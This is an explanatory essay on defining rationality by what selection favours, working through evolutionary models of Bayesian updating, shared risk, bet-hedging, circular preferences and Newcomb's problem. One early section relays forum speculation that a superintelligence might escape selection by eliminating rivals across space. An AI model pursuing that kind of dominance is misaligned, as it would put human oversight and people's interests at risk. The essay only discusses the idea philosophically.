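# Defining Rationality by What Selection Favours, and the Case of a Superintelligence Free of Selection

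## The proposal and the concepts it uses

The selection-based definition of rationality holds that to be rational is to be the kind of agent that selection favours, perhaps under idealised conditions. "Selection" here means any process in which variants differ in some trait, pass it on, and become more or less common because of its effects. Natural selection is the familiar example. Competition in markets and the training of AI systems resemble it in some respects, so the definition might extend to them.

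Aram Ebtekar, a researcher in algorithmic information theory, made the proposal in 2025 in *Time's arrow ⇒ decision theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He was responding to a long dispute in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. Some decision theorists assess an act by what it would cause, others assess it by what it would indicate about the world, and others assess whole policies (rules that say what to do in each situation) instead of single acts. Ebtekar thinks these debates often get stuck because people bring fixed ideas about physics or rationality to them. Selection seems a more secure starting point, since which agents last does not depend on anyone's intuitions about how they ought to choose. He therefore suggests basing the theory of rational agency on an idealised version of what natural selection favours.

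### The objection about superintelligence

At the end of the post, Ebtekar suggests that a superintelligence, meaning an agent far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task, might be too powerful to face any selective pressure. He asks whether defining rationality would still be meaningful in a world with such an agent, and whether the training that produced the agent could serve as selection. He leaves both questions open.

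Readers of Ebtekar's earlier post on acausal trade, *Help me understand*, raised the difficulty. In an acausal trade, two agents who can never interact each work out what the other would want and act on it, expecting the other to do the same. In Ebtekar's example, an agent who wants the multiverse to contain more triangles does something in its own universe that an imagined agent elsewhere would appreciate, hoping that the other agent makes triangles in return. He doubted that such behaviour could last, because natural selection would in time eliminate agents who spent even a small part of their resources on it. He argued that it would not help if the distant partner made copies of the trader in return, because the trader's line would still die out in its own universe.

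Several commenters answered that there might be no selection to do the eliminating. One called the argument a "red herring" because Darwinian pressure is irrelevant where only one entity exists, and a superintelligence should ensure that it has no rivals across a wide region of space. Where two such regions meet, this commenter added, both sides will have plenty of room for preferences that selection does not favour, provided that defence is easier than attack. Another commenter thought selection was unlikely to act against a civilisation that can rearrange stars, because a superintelligence works faster than evolution and can apply more intelligent optimisation to keeping itself stable. This commenter made an exception for a future in which everyone has an AI and all of them compete in a race to the bottom.

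A further reply in *Help me understand* was that selection already favours nations and companies that are partly transparent or bound by public commitments, but that selection might not continue in a technological era. On this view, civilisations that fail to take control of their own design process will be too weak to matter, and those that remain will have solved the problem of coordinating indefinitely, so selection operates early and then stops. In the post itself, Ebtekar had allowed that a sufficiently powerful AI might similarly resist selection forever, but he called the idea "highly speculative".

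### Why the argument starts from physics

The title of the 2025 post refers to the arrow of time, which is connected to rational choice by a puzzle about alternatives. Decision theories compare what an agent does with what it could have done instead. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the present state of the universe fixes every future decision, and the other options never exist. The basic laws are also reversible, meaning they work as well backwards as forwards, so they do not distinguish causes from effects. Anyone who advises agents to consider the effects of their acts therefore needs to explain what "effects" and "could have done" refer to.

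Ebtekar had offered such an account in a 2024 paper with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, using simplified model universes called causal multibaker maps. Each system in the model has a visible state and an endless hidden row of digits, which are like the results of dice already rolled. At each event, a one-to-one rule turns the current state and the next unused digit into a new state and a new digit. So someone who knew all the digits could run the history backwards exactly, while someone who sees only the visible states will see each one depend on earlier ones according to fixed probabilities. The paper's only special assumption about the start is that the digits are random and independent of one another and of the visible states.

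One example in the paper shows where the direction of time comes from. A system takes a random step (up one, down one or no move, with equal probability), copies its position into a second system that serves as a memory, and then takes another random step. Played in reverse, this ordinary history breaks no law but looks miraculous, because the first system moves to exactly the number in the memory although the two are not in contact. In reverse, the digits that supply the randomness carry traces of what has happened, so they no longer behave like independent random digits, and the behaviour at one event no longer follows from the rule for that event alone. Each event has its own stable, local probabilities only in the forward direction.

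Those forward probabilities let the paper use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In this theory, an intervention sets one variable directly, cuts it off from its causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The effects then spread only to later variables. Nobody can intervene on the universe as a whole, since nothing stands outside it. The idea is useful for smaller systems that occur many times in different surroundings.

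Evolution supplies that kind of repetition. Many creatures face much the same situation and respond with different inherited procedures. An act that one creature "could have" performed is one that some competitor does perform, and the results affect how many descendants that competitor leaves. A creature that can imagine itself in the place of each competitor, and then do what the most successful one does, has an advantage. Its choice follows deterministically from its procedure, but the procedure works by comparing options. In the 2025 post, Ebtekar extends this idea by sketching how selection might produce agents who follow causal decision theory (the view that an act should be judged by its effects). Ebtekar grants that such agents may lose out in settings where others predict their choices.

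The 2024 paper proves its results about cause, records and entropy for multibaker maps, and draws no firm conclusion about the real universe. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) gives a version of the second law for a broader class of systems, but it too assumes a coarse description in which the present state carries all the relevant information from the past. Both the 2024 paper and the post use an informal argument to get from the physics to evolved decision-makers. These limits matter less for the definition of rationality, because a reader could reject the physical story, adopt another account of causes and alternatives, and still hold that rational agents are the ones selection favours.

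### Selection and fitness

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave a standard statement of what natural selection requires. Members of a population must vary in some trait, offspring must tend to resemble their parents in that trait, and the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce. For example, in a population of green and brown beetles living on green leaves, birds that hunt by sight may catch more of the brown ones. If offspring tend to share their parents' colour, green beetles will become more common. If colour depended only on what each beetle ate as a larva, the loss of brown beetles would not change the mix of colours in the next generation.

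Small differences are enough. Let *p* be the share of green beetles, and let green and brown beetles leave on average *w*<sub>G</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> offspring. The share of green beetles in the next generation is

*p*′ = *p* *w*<sub>G</sub> / (*p* *w*<sub>G</sub> + (1 − *p*) *w*<sub>B</sub>).

With *w*<sub>G</sub> = 1.1 and *w*<sub>B</sub> = 1, a green variant that starts as one beetle in a hundred makes up more than half of the population after 49 generations.

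In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, discussing whether AI systems will evolve, note that Lewontin's conditions do not specify what causes the differences in reproduction. The cause could be a hungry bird or a pigeon breeder who prefers fantails. The proposal can therefore apply beyond wild nature, but it is incomplete until someone specifies the selection process, because birds and breeders favour different traits.

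Fitness is a variant's expected success at leaving copies or descendants in a given environment. Because fitness is expected success, luck doesn't affect it. If hail destroys one of two identical seedlings, the survivor was no fitter than the other. Fitness also depends on the environment, so a white coat that helps a hare on snow can expose it on bare ground.

Ebtekar specifies "idealised" selection because real selection is imperfect. Useful variants may never arise, chance may wipe them out, and surroundings may change faster than a species can adapt. For example, rolling into a ball protects a hedgehog well against foxes but poorly against cars. Idealised selection excludes such accidents by assuming, say, unlimited time, ample variation and a stated range of environments. Ebtekar does not list the conditions, though what selection favours depends heavily on them. If the environments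 contain foxes but no cars, idealised selection favours rolling up.

### Standards of rational choice

Decision theorists usually describe rational choice without mentioning descendants. Their central quantity is expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by probability. For outcomes *o*<sub>i</sub> with probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub> and utilities *u*(*o*<sub>i</sub>), it is the sum of *p*<sub>i</sub>*u*(*o*<sub>i</sub>). A coin toss that yields 10 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 5, so an agent who maximises expected utility prefers it to a guaranteed 4. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome and need not be proportional to money, so a cautious person can rationally turn down a bet that would make money on average.

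An agent is coherent if no pattern in its preferences or beliefs leads it to a loss it could have avoided. Someone who would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea is incoherent, because they can end up with their original tea and three pennies less. Instrumental rationality is choosing well how to pursue one's goals, whatever they are. A burglar who checks that the owners are away before breaking in is instrumentally rational, but calling him so doesn't imply approval of burglary.

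Expected utility and fitness are both averages over what might happen, so they are easy to confuse, but a choice can do very well on one and very badly on the other. A couple who want no children and use reliable contraception may be choosing very well given what they want, while giving up all their direct reproductive success.

In a 2006 essay on the meanings of rationality, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik sorted out the resulting confusion between disciplines. He observed that philosophers and psychologists generally call a belief or action rational when someone reaches it by sound reasoning. Economists look for consistent choices, which an observer could describe as maximising some utility, however the chooser arrived at them. Biologists call behaviour rational when it maximises fitness. A bacterium that swims towards sugar can meet the biologists' standard without reasoning, while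 the childless couple can fail that standard and still meet the other two.

Ebtekar's proposal starts from something close to the biologists' sense of rationality and applies it to disputes in decision theory where the reasoning on every side looks sound and each side's choices are consistent. Fitness, or success under some idealised selection, would determine which way of choosing is correct.

### Three claims about selection and rationality

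Some of the proposal's appeal may come from weaker ideas that sound like it. Nearly everyone who accepts evolution would agree that selection produced rational agents, at least in the human case. This historical claim doesn't define rationality, just as the fact that selection produced eyes doesn't mean that seeing consists in having been selected.

A bolder idea is that what selection favours is evidence of what is rational. If one way of choosing keeps beating its rivals across many environments, that is some reason to think it is a good way to choose. But this evidence can mislead. Selection might favour overconfidence in some population, and on this view overconfidence would still be a mistake.

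The selection-based definition does not allow that reservation. If being rational just means being what selection favours, then overconfidence is rational wherever the relevant kind of selection favours it. A defender of the definition can avoid this conclusion only by changing the selection process, for instance by idealising it further.

Ebtekar's phrase that a theory of rational agency should be "based on" selection fits either the evidential view or the definition, but his closing questions suggest the definition. If a superintelligence escaped selection, the historical claim would be unaffected, since it concerns the past. On the evidential view, we would lose one source of information, but there would still be a fact about whether the superintelligence chose well. The word "rational" might lose its meaning only if selection were part of its definition.

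He may also have had the more modest aim of describing the agents that will exist in the long run, since *Help me understand* refers to a "descriptive theory of rationality or morality". But calling a choice irrational normally also gives the person a reason not to make it. A thought experiment that Ebtekar takes from Samuel Alexander shows the difference between describing agents and advising them. Earth has a one-way portal to Paradise, and at first most people would probably go through. For Earth's ecosystem, each departure is the same as a death. After enough generations, the people who remain will fear the portal as they fear dying, even if they can see Paradise on the other side. This forecast of who will be left on Earth is hard to fault. But under the definition, those who stay are also the rational ones, and anyone who walks through to be happy has made a mistake.

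## What natural selection favours when outcomes are uncertain

According to standard decision theory, an agent who doesn't know what will happen should revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Bayes' rule takes only the cases in which the evidence appears, and sets the new probability of a hypothesis to the share of those cases in which it is true. Under many conditions, natural selection favours animals that behave as if they revised probabilities and chose acts in this way.

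### Responding to signals

In a simple example, an animal is feeding in long grass, and a predator is nearby with probability 0.1. If the predator is there, the animal hears a rustle with probability 0.8. If not, the wind makes the same sound with probability 0.2. An animal that flees leaves 4 offspring on average. One that stays to feed leaves 5 if there is no predator and none if there is.

Out of 100 such occasions, the animal will hear a rustle on 26, and a predator will be there on 8 of those. The probability of a predator after a rustle is therefore 8/26, or about 0.31. Staying would then yield about 3.5 offspring on average, so fleeing, which yields 4, is better. If there is no rustle, the probability is 2/74, or about 0.03, and staying is better because it yields about 4.9. An animal that flees only when it hears a rustle averages 4.64 offspring over all occasions, compared with 4.5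 for one that always stays, 4 for one that always flees, and 3.86 for one that flees only when it hears no rustle. In a population containing all four kinds, the animals that flee only when they hear a rustle will take over.

The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, proved that this holds whatever the numbers. He considers a policy *x* that assigns an act *x*(*E*) to each signal *E*. If an act *a* yields *V*<sub>θ</sub>(*a*) offspring when the state of the world is *θ*, the policy's average number of offspring is

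*W*(*x*) = Σ<sub>E</sub> *p*(*E*) [ Σ<sub>θ</sub> *p*(*θ* | *E*) *V*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*(*E*)) ].

The part in brackets is the average yield of the act assigned to signal *E*, using the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after that signal. Changing the act for one signal doesn't affect the terms for the others, so the total is largest exactly when every bracketed term is largest. The fittest policies therefore respond to each signal with an act that has the highest expected number of offspring given that signal.

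This result covers overcautious rivals as well as inattentive ones. In Okasha's example, there is no predator half the time, a snake a third of the time and a leopard a sixth of the time, and an alarm reveals that a predator is present but not which one. Climbing a tree yields 4 offspring if the predator is a snake and none if it is a leopard, while fleeing yields 1 or 2. An animal that tries to avoid the worst outcome flees at every alarm and averages 5.67 offspring, while one that climbs averages 6.33, even though it gets none whenever a leopard comes.

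Okasha notes that the theorem concerns a policy, which is only a pattern of responses. An animal can follow "run from rustles" by reflex, without beliefs. An animal with beliefs and desires could produce the same pattern by updating with Bayes' rule and maximising expected utility, provided that its initial probabilities match the true frequencies and its desires match the effects on reproduction. If predators became rarer, present only 2 per cent of the time, a rustle would raise the probability of a predator to just 0.08 and staying would be best. Animals with the reflex would then leave fewer offspring until selection replaced it, while a Bayesian that learned the new frequency could adjust at once.

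### Cooper's reduction of logic to biology

William Cooper, of the University of California, Berkeley, had earlier made a much larger claim, that the laws of logic are themselves consequences of the laws of evolution. People usually treat the laws of logic as fixed and suppose that evolution weeded out creatures who broke them. In *The Biology of Logic*, the opening chapter of his book *The Evolution of Reason*, Cooper (2001) compares this view to Ptolemy's mistake of putting a motionless earth at the centre of the heavens, because it gives logic the central place he thinks belongs to evolution. The philosopher David Miller (2009), in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, reports Cooper's comparison with flight. To understand how birds fly, we need aerodynamics as well as the history of wings. Because Cooper derives logic from evolution, he thinks the evolutionary history is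 enough to understand reasoning.

Cooper's derivation, in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Decision Logic* (2001), begins with life-history strategies, which are an organism's ways of growing, behaving and reproducing. He draws them as trees that branch at both inherited differences and chance events. Miller illustrates this with a population in which some animals have shells and some do not, and in which an animal that a predator has detected either digs or runs. If predators detect a fifth of the shelled animals and catch half of the detected ones that dig, nine tenths of the shelled diggers survive. Miller then relabels the same tree for a smuggler choosing between a speedboat and a dinghy, who can decide what to do with the same calculation a biologist uses to predict which animals will spread. If the coastguard notices a speedboat with probability 0.2, and the smuggler's attempt to bluff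 then fails half the time, he keeps his boat with probability 0.9.

The next step uses a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, there are probabilities and utilities for which the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Cooper's *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)* (2001) contains a theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies (those that no rival strategy can displace) satisfy Savage's conditions. Probability theory then follows from patterns of choice. Cooper moves from probability to deductive logic by treating an inference as valid if making the premises probable enough makes the conclusion as probable as one likes. He then extends the argument from logic to mathematics.

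Miller rejects most of this chain. He objects that the probability theory Cooper relies on already contains the logic Cooper wants to derive from it, since its axioms treat a sentence and its double negation as equivalent. Other versions of probability theory avoid that assumption, but someone would have to prove a counterpart of Savage's theorem for them. Cooper also appeals to the early twentieth-century programme of deriving mathematics from logic, but that programme needed additional axioms, such as one stating that there are infinitely many things. Miller finds nothing in the book to suggest how biology could supply them.

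Miller's main objection is to Cooper's step from populations to decision-makers. Real life-history trees have too many branches for selection to try out a separate response to every situation, so Cooper supposes that selection came to favour creatures who build a decision tree in their heads, estimate the probabilities and work out the best act. He concedes that this would "hardly seem a serious evolutionary possibility" if humans had not already done it. Miller denies that they have. He sees no evidence that subjective probabilities play an important part in human or animal decisions, and few stable frequencies in the world for them to track. He says sensible people guess which act will turn out best, look out for signs that they were wrong, and correct themselves.

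The circularity objection is serious for Cooper's claim about logic, but the selection-based definition of rationality doesn't depend on that claim. It also doesn't require people to have evolved as Bayesian calculators, because idealised selection can rank policies that no real creature follows. Miller's remark about stable frequencies matters more, because Okasha's proof, like Cooper's, compares policies under fixed probabilities. If the frequencies keep changing, selection may not favour any single policy in the long run.

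The formal proof in the book's *Appendix* also assumes the conditions of one population model, which Cooper calls Model 1. This restriction matters because the agreement between selection and decision theory depends on how the members of a population share their risks.

### Risks that a whole population shares

In his theorem, Okasha measures success by the average number of offspring. He notes that this is the right measure only if the population is large and each member's risk is independent of the others'. A predator that catches one animal usually leaves the rest alone, whereas a harsh winter affects every animal at once.

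Suppose parents using one strategy leave 3 offspring per parent in good years and 0.5 in bad years, for an average of 1.75. Good and bad years are equally likely, and all parents using the strategy experience the same year. Parents using a rival strategy leave 1.4 offspring per parent every year. Because each generation multiplies the last, long-run growth depends on the product of the yearly numbers. Over five good years and five bad ones, the population using the variable strategy grows by a factor of about 7.6, and the population using the steady strategy grows by a factor of about 29.

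The long-run growth of a strategy follows the geometric mean of its yearly output. If state *s* has probability *p*(*s*) and the strategy then leaves *r*(*s*) offspring per parent, this is

*G* = exp( Σ<sub>s</sub> *p*(*s*) log *r*(*s*) ).

Taking logarithms turns the product of yearly growth factors into a sum, and over many years the average logarithm settles at its expected value. For the variable strategy, *G* is the square root of 3 × 0.5, or about 1.22, which is less than 1.4. The variable line still always has the larger expected *size*, because a few extremely lucky histories pull the average up. But its chance of being ahead is about 38 per cent after ten years and 7 per cent after a hundred, and it keeps falling towards zero.

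Independent risks reverse the result. If each parent has its own fair coin toss, about half of a large population leaves 3 offspring and half leaves 0.5 every year. The variable strategy then reliably multiplies by about 1.75 each year and displaces the steady one. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, explains the contrast with two approximate formulas by the biologist John Gillespie. When risks are independent, a type's fitness is its average output minus the variance divided by the population size, so the variance hardly matters in a large population. When the whole type shares a risk, its fitness is its average output minus half the variance, regardless of population size.

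As Okasha points out, this gives animals two reasons to be cautious. First, an animal might prefer 5 units of food for certain to an even chance of 9 or 1 because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last. That preference fits expected utility theory, with offspring as the utility. The second reason applies even if offspring rise in proportion to food. When all the animals that gamble win or lose together, selection favours the certain 5, because the geometric mean of 9 and 1 is 3.

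Most real risks are partly shared and partly individual. In a model that Okasha takes from the biologist John McNamara and the economist Arthur Robson, one averages over individual luck within each kind of year, then takes the geometric mean across years. Robson used it to construct two gambles. In the first, a single coin toss decides whether everyone in the population leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1. In the second, each individual tosses its own coin for 8.5 offspring or 1. An individual who wants more offspring should take the first gamble, because its good result is better and its bad result is the same. But a population that takes the first gamble grows by a factor of 3 a year, while one that takes the second grows by a factor of 4.75.

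Shared danger also changes the example of the animal in the grass. In this version the numbers are the same, but the predator is a deadly winter that hits everyone in the same year, the rustle is a warning that everyone receives, and fleeing is migration. Leaving only after a warning still has the highest average, 4.64. But in 2 per cent of years the winter comes without warning and kills everyone who follows that policy. The policy has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century and is certain to disappear eventually. Of the four simple policies, only leaving every year lasts, although two of the others have higher averages.

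How cautious selection makes an animal depends on how much is at stake. Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, use a number *w* between 0 and 1 to measure how far a choice affects an individual's total success. A reward of *a* gives a fitness of (1 − *w*) + *wa*. Selection favours the highest geometric mean of the rewards when *w* is close to 1, and the highest ordinary average when it is close to 0. It therefore conflicts most with simple averaging when a choice is close to a matter of life and death. If the choice between the two strategies above affects only a tenth of each animal's success (*w* = 0.1), the variable strategy yields a fitness of 1.2 or 0.95, with a geometric mean of about 1.07, and beats the steady strategy's 1.04.

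The geometric mean is also an incomplete measure of lasting success, because it describes growth over unlimited time in a population large enough to survive its worst years. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* emphasises that the strategy with the best chance of avoiding extinction need not have the highest geometric mean or the lowest variance. The conditions of idealised selection therefore have to include how long selection lasts, how large the population is and which risks its members share.

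### Bet-hedging

Sometimes the most successful type is one whose members behave differently from one another. Suppose a desert plant can grow in a form that leaves 3 offspring in wet years and none in dry years, or in a form that does the reverse, and that wet and dry years are equally likely. A line of plants that always takes the same form dies out in the first year that doesn't suit it. If a gene instead makes each seed develop into one form or the other at random, with equal probability, half of its carriers leave 3 offspring every year, so the line grows by a steady factor of 1.5.

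The mixing has to happen within a single inherited type. Two separate lines, one for each form, would not protect each other, because only the dry-year line would survive a dry year, and it would pass on only its own form. Biologists call the random gene's strategy diversified bet-hedging. Conservative bet-hedging accepts a lower average in return for steadier results, as the strategy that always leaves 1.4 does. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* warns that researchers often apply the term to any variety in a population without checking whether it reduces the type's risk. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, the original case was annual plants that leave some of their seeds ungerminated. The same arithmetic applies to wealth that an investor keeps reinvesting.

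The animals facing a deadly winter can hedge too. Under the best policy, all of them leave after a warning and about 86 per cent stay if there is none. The line then grows by a factor of about 4.42 a year, compared with 4 if all of them leave every year. Bayes' rule still matters, because the best share to keep at home depends on the probability of a deadly winter after no warning, which remains 2/74. However, the fittest policy now maximises a different quantity.

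Bet-hedging conflicts with a central principle of expected utility theory, the independence axiom. If an agent prefers *a* to *b*, the axiom requires it also to prefer a gamble that gives *a* with some probability, and *c* otherwise, to the same gamble with *b* in place of *a*. It follows that a coin toss between two options can never be better than both of them. If the wet-year form is at least as good as the dry-year form, for example, tossing a coin between them just replaces half the chance of getting the wet-year form with a chance of something no better. Yet selection favours the mixture over either form alone.

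A plant of either pure type will leave 3 offspring or none with equal probability, and so will a plant whose form is determined at random. The three cases differ in how a plant's outcome is correlated with those of its relatives, which the individual's odds don't show.

Animals and people violate the independence axiom. Okasha cites experiments in which rats violated it in much the same way as humans do, which he takes to suggest a common evolutionary origin. The best-known human case is the Allais paradox. In a survey by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 82 per cent of people preferred a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400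 removed from each option, so the axiom requires people to choose the same way both times.

Fan and colleagues explain these answers by supposing that people have inherited a habit of maximising the geometric mean, and that they treat the choice involving a guaranteed $2,400 as more important. For a person with an endowment equivalent to $14,000, their rule gives the usual pair of answers if *w* is above 0.843 in the first choice and below it in the second. The explanation depends on letting *w* change, because at any fixed *w* the rule amounts to expected utility with a logarithmic scale, which cannot produce both answers. Selection for steady growth may have contributed to the paradox, but the survey cannot show that it did. Okasha likewise leaves open whether evolution explains the violations that economists have found.

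### When everyone chooses correctly

Diversity can matter so much that selection eliminates the individuals who choose best. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) illustrates this with two ferries, one well maintained and one leaking. Passengers who can work out which ferry is safer all board that one, while muddled passengers end up on both. If the safer ferry sinks, all the passengers who reasoned correctly drown, but some of the muddled ones survive.

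In the formal model, agents choose repeatedly between acts A and B. In each round, A is the right act with probability *P*, which is greater than one half, and everyone who chose the wrong act drops out. Types of agent differ in their probability of choosing A, and Kuhle calls an agent rational if it always chooses A, since that maximises its own chance of survival. With *P* = 0.9, an agent who always chooses A has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds, while an agent who tosses a fair coin has about one chance in a thousand. But all the agents who always choose A survive or drop out together, so the chance that *any* of them lasts ten rounds is also about 35 per cent, and it falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Half of the remaining coin-tossers choose the right act in each round, so some of them always survive.

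That last guarantee depends on Kuhle's assumption of an infinite population. Of a million coin-tossers without offspring, about one would remain after twenty rounds. He argues that the same pattern would appear if successful risk-takers also had more offspring. He also gives a financial version in which all rational investors hold the same well-diversified portfolio and fail in the same crash, while a few of the investors who each put everything into one random asset survive.

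After many rounds, the most numerous surviving types will be those who choose A about as often as A is right. With *P* = 0.9, they would board the leaking ferry about one time in ten, knowing that it was leaking. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, in which each individual chooses between two acts only once in its life, makes the general point that seemingly irrational behaviour may be irrational for the individual but not necessarily for the population. Kuhle's result is paradoxical only if "choosing correctly" means maximising one's own chance of survival. Under the selection-based definition, only those who mix their choices would count as rational. A passenger would then be rational for sometimes boarding the worse ferry, even though doing so helps neither that passenger nor anyone else on either boat.

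### Restoring expected utility

One reply to these examples is that the fittest agents do maximise expected utility, if utility is defined correctly. Okasha shows that when everyone shares the same risk, the right measure is the logarithm of the number of offspring. On that scale, the steady strategy scores 0.34 and the strategy that leaves 3 or 0.5 scores 0.20, so an expected utility maximiser picks the steady one. When risks are independent, the right measure is the number of offspring, and an agent who used the logarithm would wrongly reject the variable strategy. If risks are partly shared and partly individual, neither scale works. In Robson's pair of gambles, every utility function that increases with one's own offspring favours the even chance of 9 or 1 over the even chance of 8.5 or 1, but selection favours the reverse.

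The biologist Alan Grafen and the economist Philip Curry avoided this problem by measuring utility as an individual's offspring relative to the population average. Suppose that four fifths of the desert plants currently take the wet-year form. The population then averages 2.4 offspring in wet years and 0.6 in dry ones. A plant in the wet-year form leaves 3/2.4, or 1.25 times the average, in wet years and nothing in dry ones, for an expected score of 0.625. A plant in the dry-year form leaves five times the average in dry years, for an expected score of 2.5. An agent maximising relative offspring would choose the dry-year form until the two forms were equally common. At that point both forms score 1, and so does tossing a coin between them. The agent doesn't have to prefer the coin toss to both forms, so it no longer violates the independence axiom.

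An animal would make the same choices if it counted only its own offspring but gave extra weight to years in which the population does badly. In the example, it would act as if dry years had a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. An organism that considers only its average survival and fertility will overrate uncertain strategies, and it can correct this by weighting probabilities pessimistically.

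Even expected relative success ranks the long-run winner only as joint best when the two forms of desert plant are equally common. A line that always takes the wet-year form then has the same expected relative score as the random mixers, but it still dies out in the first dry year. To maximise expected relative success, an animal would also have to know how well everyone else was doing, which Okasha thinks is probably impossible for most organisms. Evolution may have produced only creatures that care about food, sex and their own offspring, and we should then expect them to violate expected utility theory. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* extends the point to learning. When risks are shared, a creature that always chooses the act with the most expected offspring might do better by updating in a non-Bayesian way. Okasha calls it an "intriguing possibility" that this has something to do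 with people's poor handling of probabilities, but he doesn't claim that it explains their errors.

In *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989), Cooper observed that it can be adaptive to bet on one event while knowing that another is more probable, as the surviving ferry passengers do. He suggested that the classical standard of rationality may be wrong or incomplete, and that evolutionary theory should supply a more general one. In *Radical Reductionism in Logic* (2001), he applied the same thinking to logic itself, arguing that some perfectly acceptable evolutionary models lead to logics that differ significantly from the classical one. He described the view that biology is all there is to logic as an extreme position, which he wanted to state in pure form before considering compromises.

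This is close to Ebtekar's 2025 proposal, and more consistent than a theory that appeals to evolution only when the results are familiar. It also means that the theorem deriving Savage's conditions from evolution cannot count as independent support for classical decision theory. The theorem shows what selection favours in one kind of population, and Cooper accepts that selection favours something else in other kinds. Whether such results refute the selection-based definition depends partly on whether the meaning of "rational" can be revised this much.

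### Preferences that go in a circle

Transitivity is another basic requirement of decision theory. An agent who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal that maximises its fitness can violate this requirement. This can happen because the options an animal has now affect what it can expect to find later, and an option it passes over may still be valuable as insurance against a run of bad luck.

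The effect appears even in a simple case. A bird needs two units of food to survive the night and has two attempts to find them. Two kinds of food are available wherever the bird is, and both will still be there for the second attempt.

- Food A gives two units with probability 0.35, and otherwise nothing.
- Food B gives two units with probability 0.3, one unit with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing.
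- Food C gives one unit with probability 0.7, and otherwise nothing.

After the first attempt, the bird makes the second choice that gives it the best chance of reaching two units. Its chance of surviving the night then depends on its first choice as follows.

| Foods available | Survival chance by first choice | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 0.5775; B: 0.575 | A |
| B and C | B: 0.59; C: 0.58 | B |
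| A and C | A: 0.5775; C: 0.595 | C |

The bird should take A over B, B over C, and C over A. Food C is a good way to find one more unit but can never supply two at once, so it is most useful alongside a food that can. With A and C available, the bird does better to start with C, because A is the best hope if the first attempt fails. B is a weaker reserve than A, and it also has some chance of yielding a single unit, after which C can supply the second, so the bird should start with B when the choice is between B and C. The margins are small, but they are enough for selection to act on over many generations.

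McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found similar circular preferences in animals that maximise their long-term rate of food gain. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains that these cases assume that the options available now indicate what will be available soon, and that at least one of them takes a different amount of time to handle. An animal that spends a long time on one item may find that a better one has gone. A small property developer who renovates one house at a time is in the same position. If only houses A and B are for sale, B may be the better purchase, but if a third house, C, is also for sale, A can become the best choice, even if the developer doesn't buy C. This also breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an inferior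 option should not change the choice between the others.

Yet the bird, unlike someone who pays to swap tea, coffee and cocoa in a circle, consistently maximises its chance of surviving the night. Its preferences look circular only when we name the options by the food it takes first. "A with B in reserve" and "A with C in reserve" are different prospects, and if we list them separately, the bird's preferences form an ordinary ranking. So these cases count against reading an animal's values directly from its visible choices, and much less against expected utility theory itself. Bet-hedging is harder to reconcile with the theory, since no fuller description of a single plant's own chances will explain why it should randomise.

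Not every inconsistency in nature is beneficial. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes experiments with a worm that finds food by smell. When offered two odours and a neutral liquid, the worms preferred one odour by about two to one. When the experimenters replaced the liquid with a third odour, which attracted only about a tenth of the worms, the preference between the first two reversed. The experimenters attribute this to interference between the odours inside single sensory neurons. The reversal may therefore be a side effect of a simple nervous system, and may have persisted because it did not reduce the worms' reproductive success. Other animals choose consistently when doing so benefits them. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports that male fruit flies rank different lines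 of females in a consistent order, and that following this order gives them more offspring.

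## What selection favours when choices are predicted or correlated

In the rustling grass example, the predator was present or absent regardless of how the animal would respond. Many other dangers and opportunities depend on what an animal is inclined to do, because others anticipate it. A bully picks on victims who won't fight back, and a neighbour shares food with those who seem likely to return the favour. Decision theorists disagree most about cases like these, so these cases are an important test of Ebtekar's appeal to selection.

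### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a person who sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and who may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both yields an extra $1,000. Yet people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000.

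Suppose that the predictor is right with probability *p* about either kind of person. On average, one-boxers receive 1,000,000*p* dollars, and two-boxers receive

1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*.

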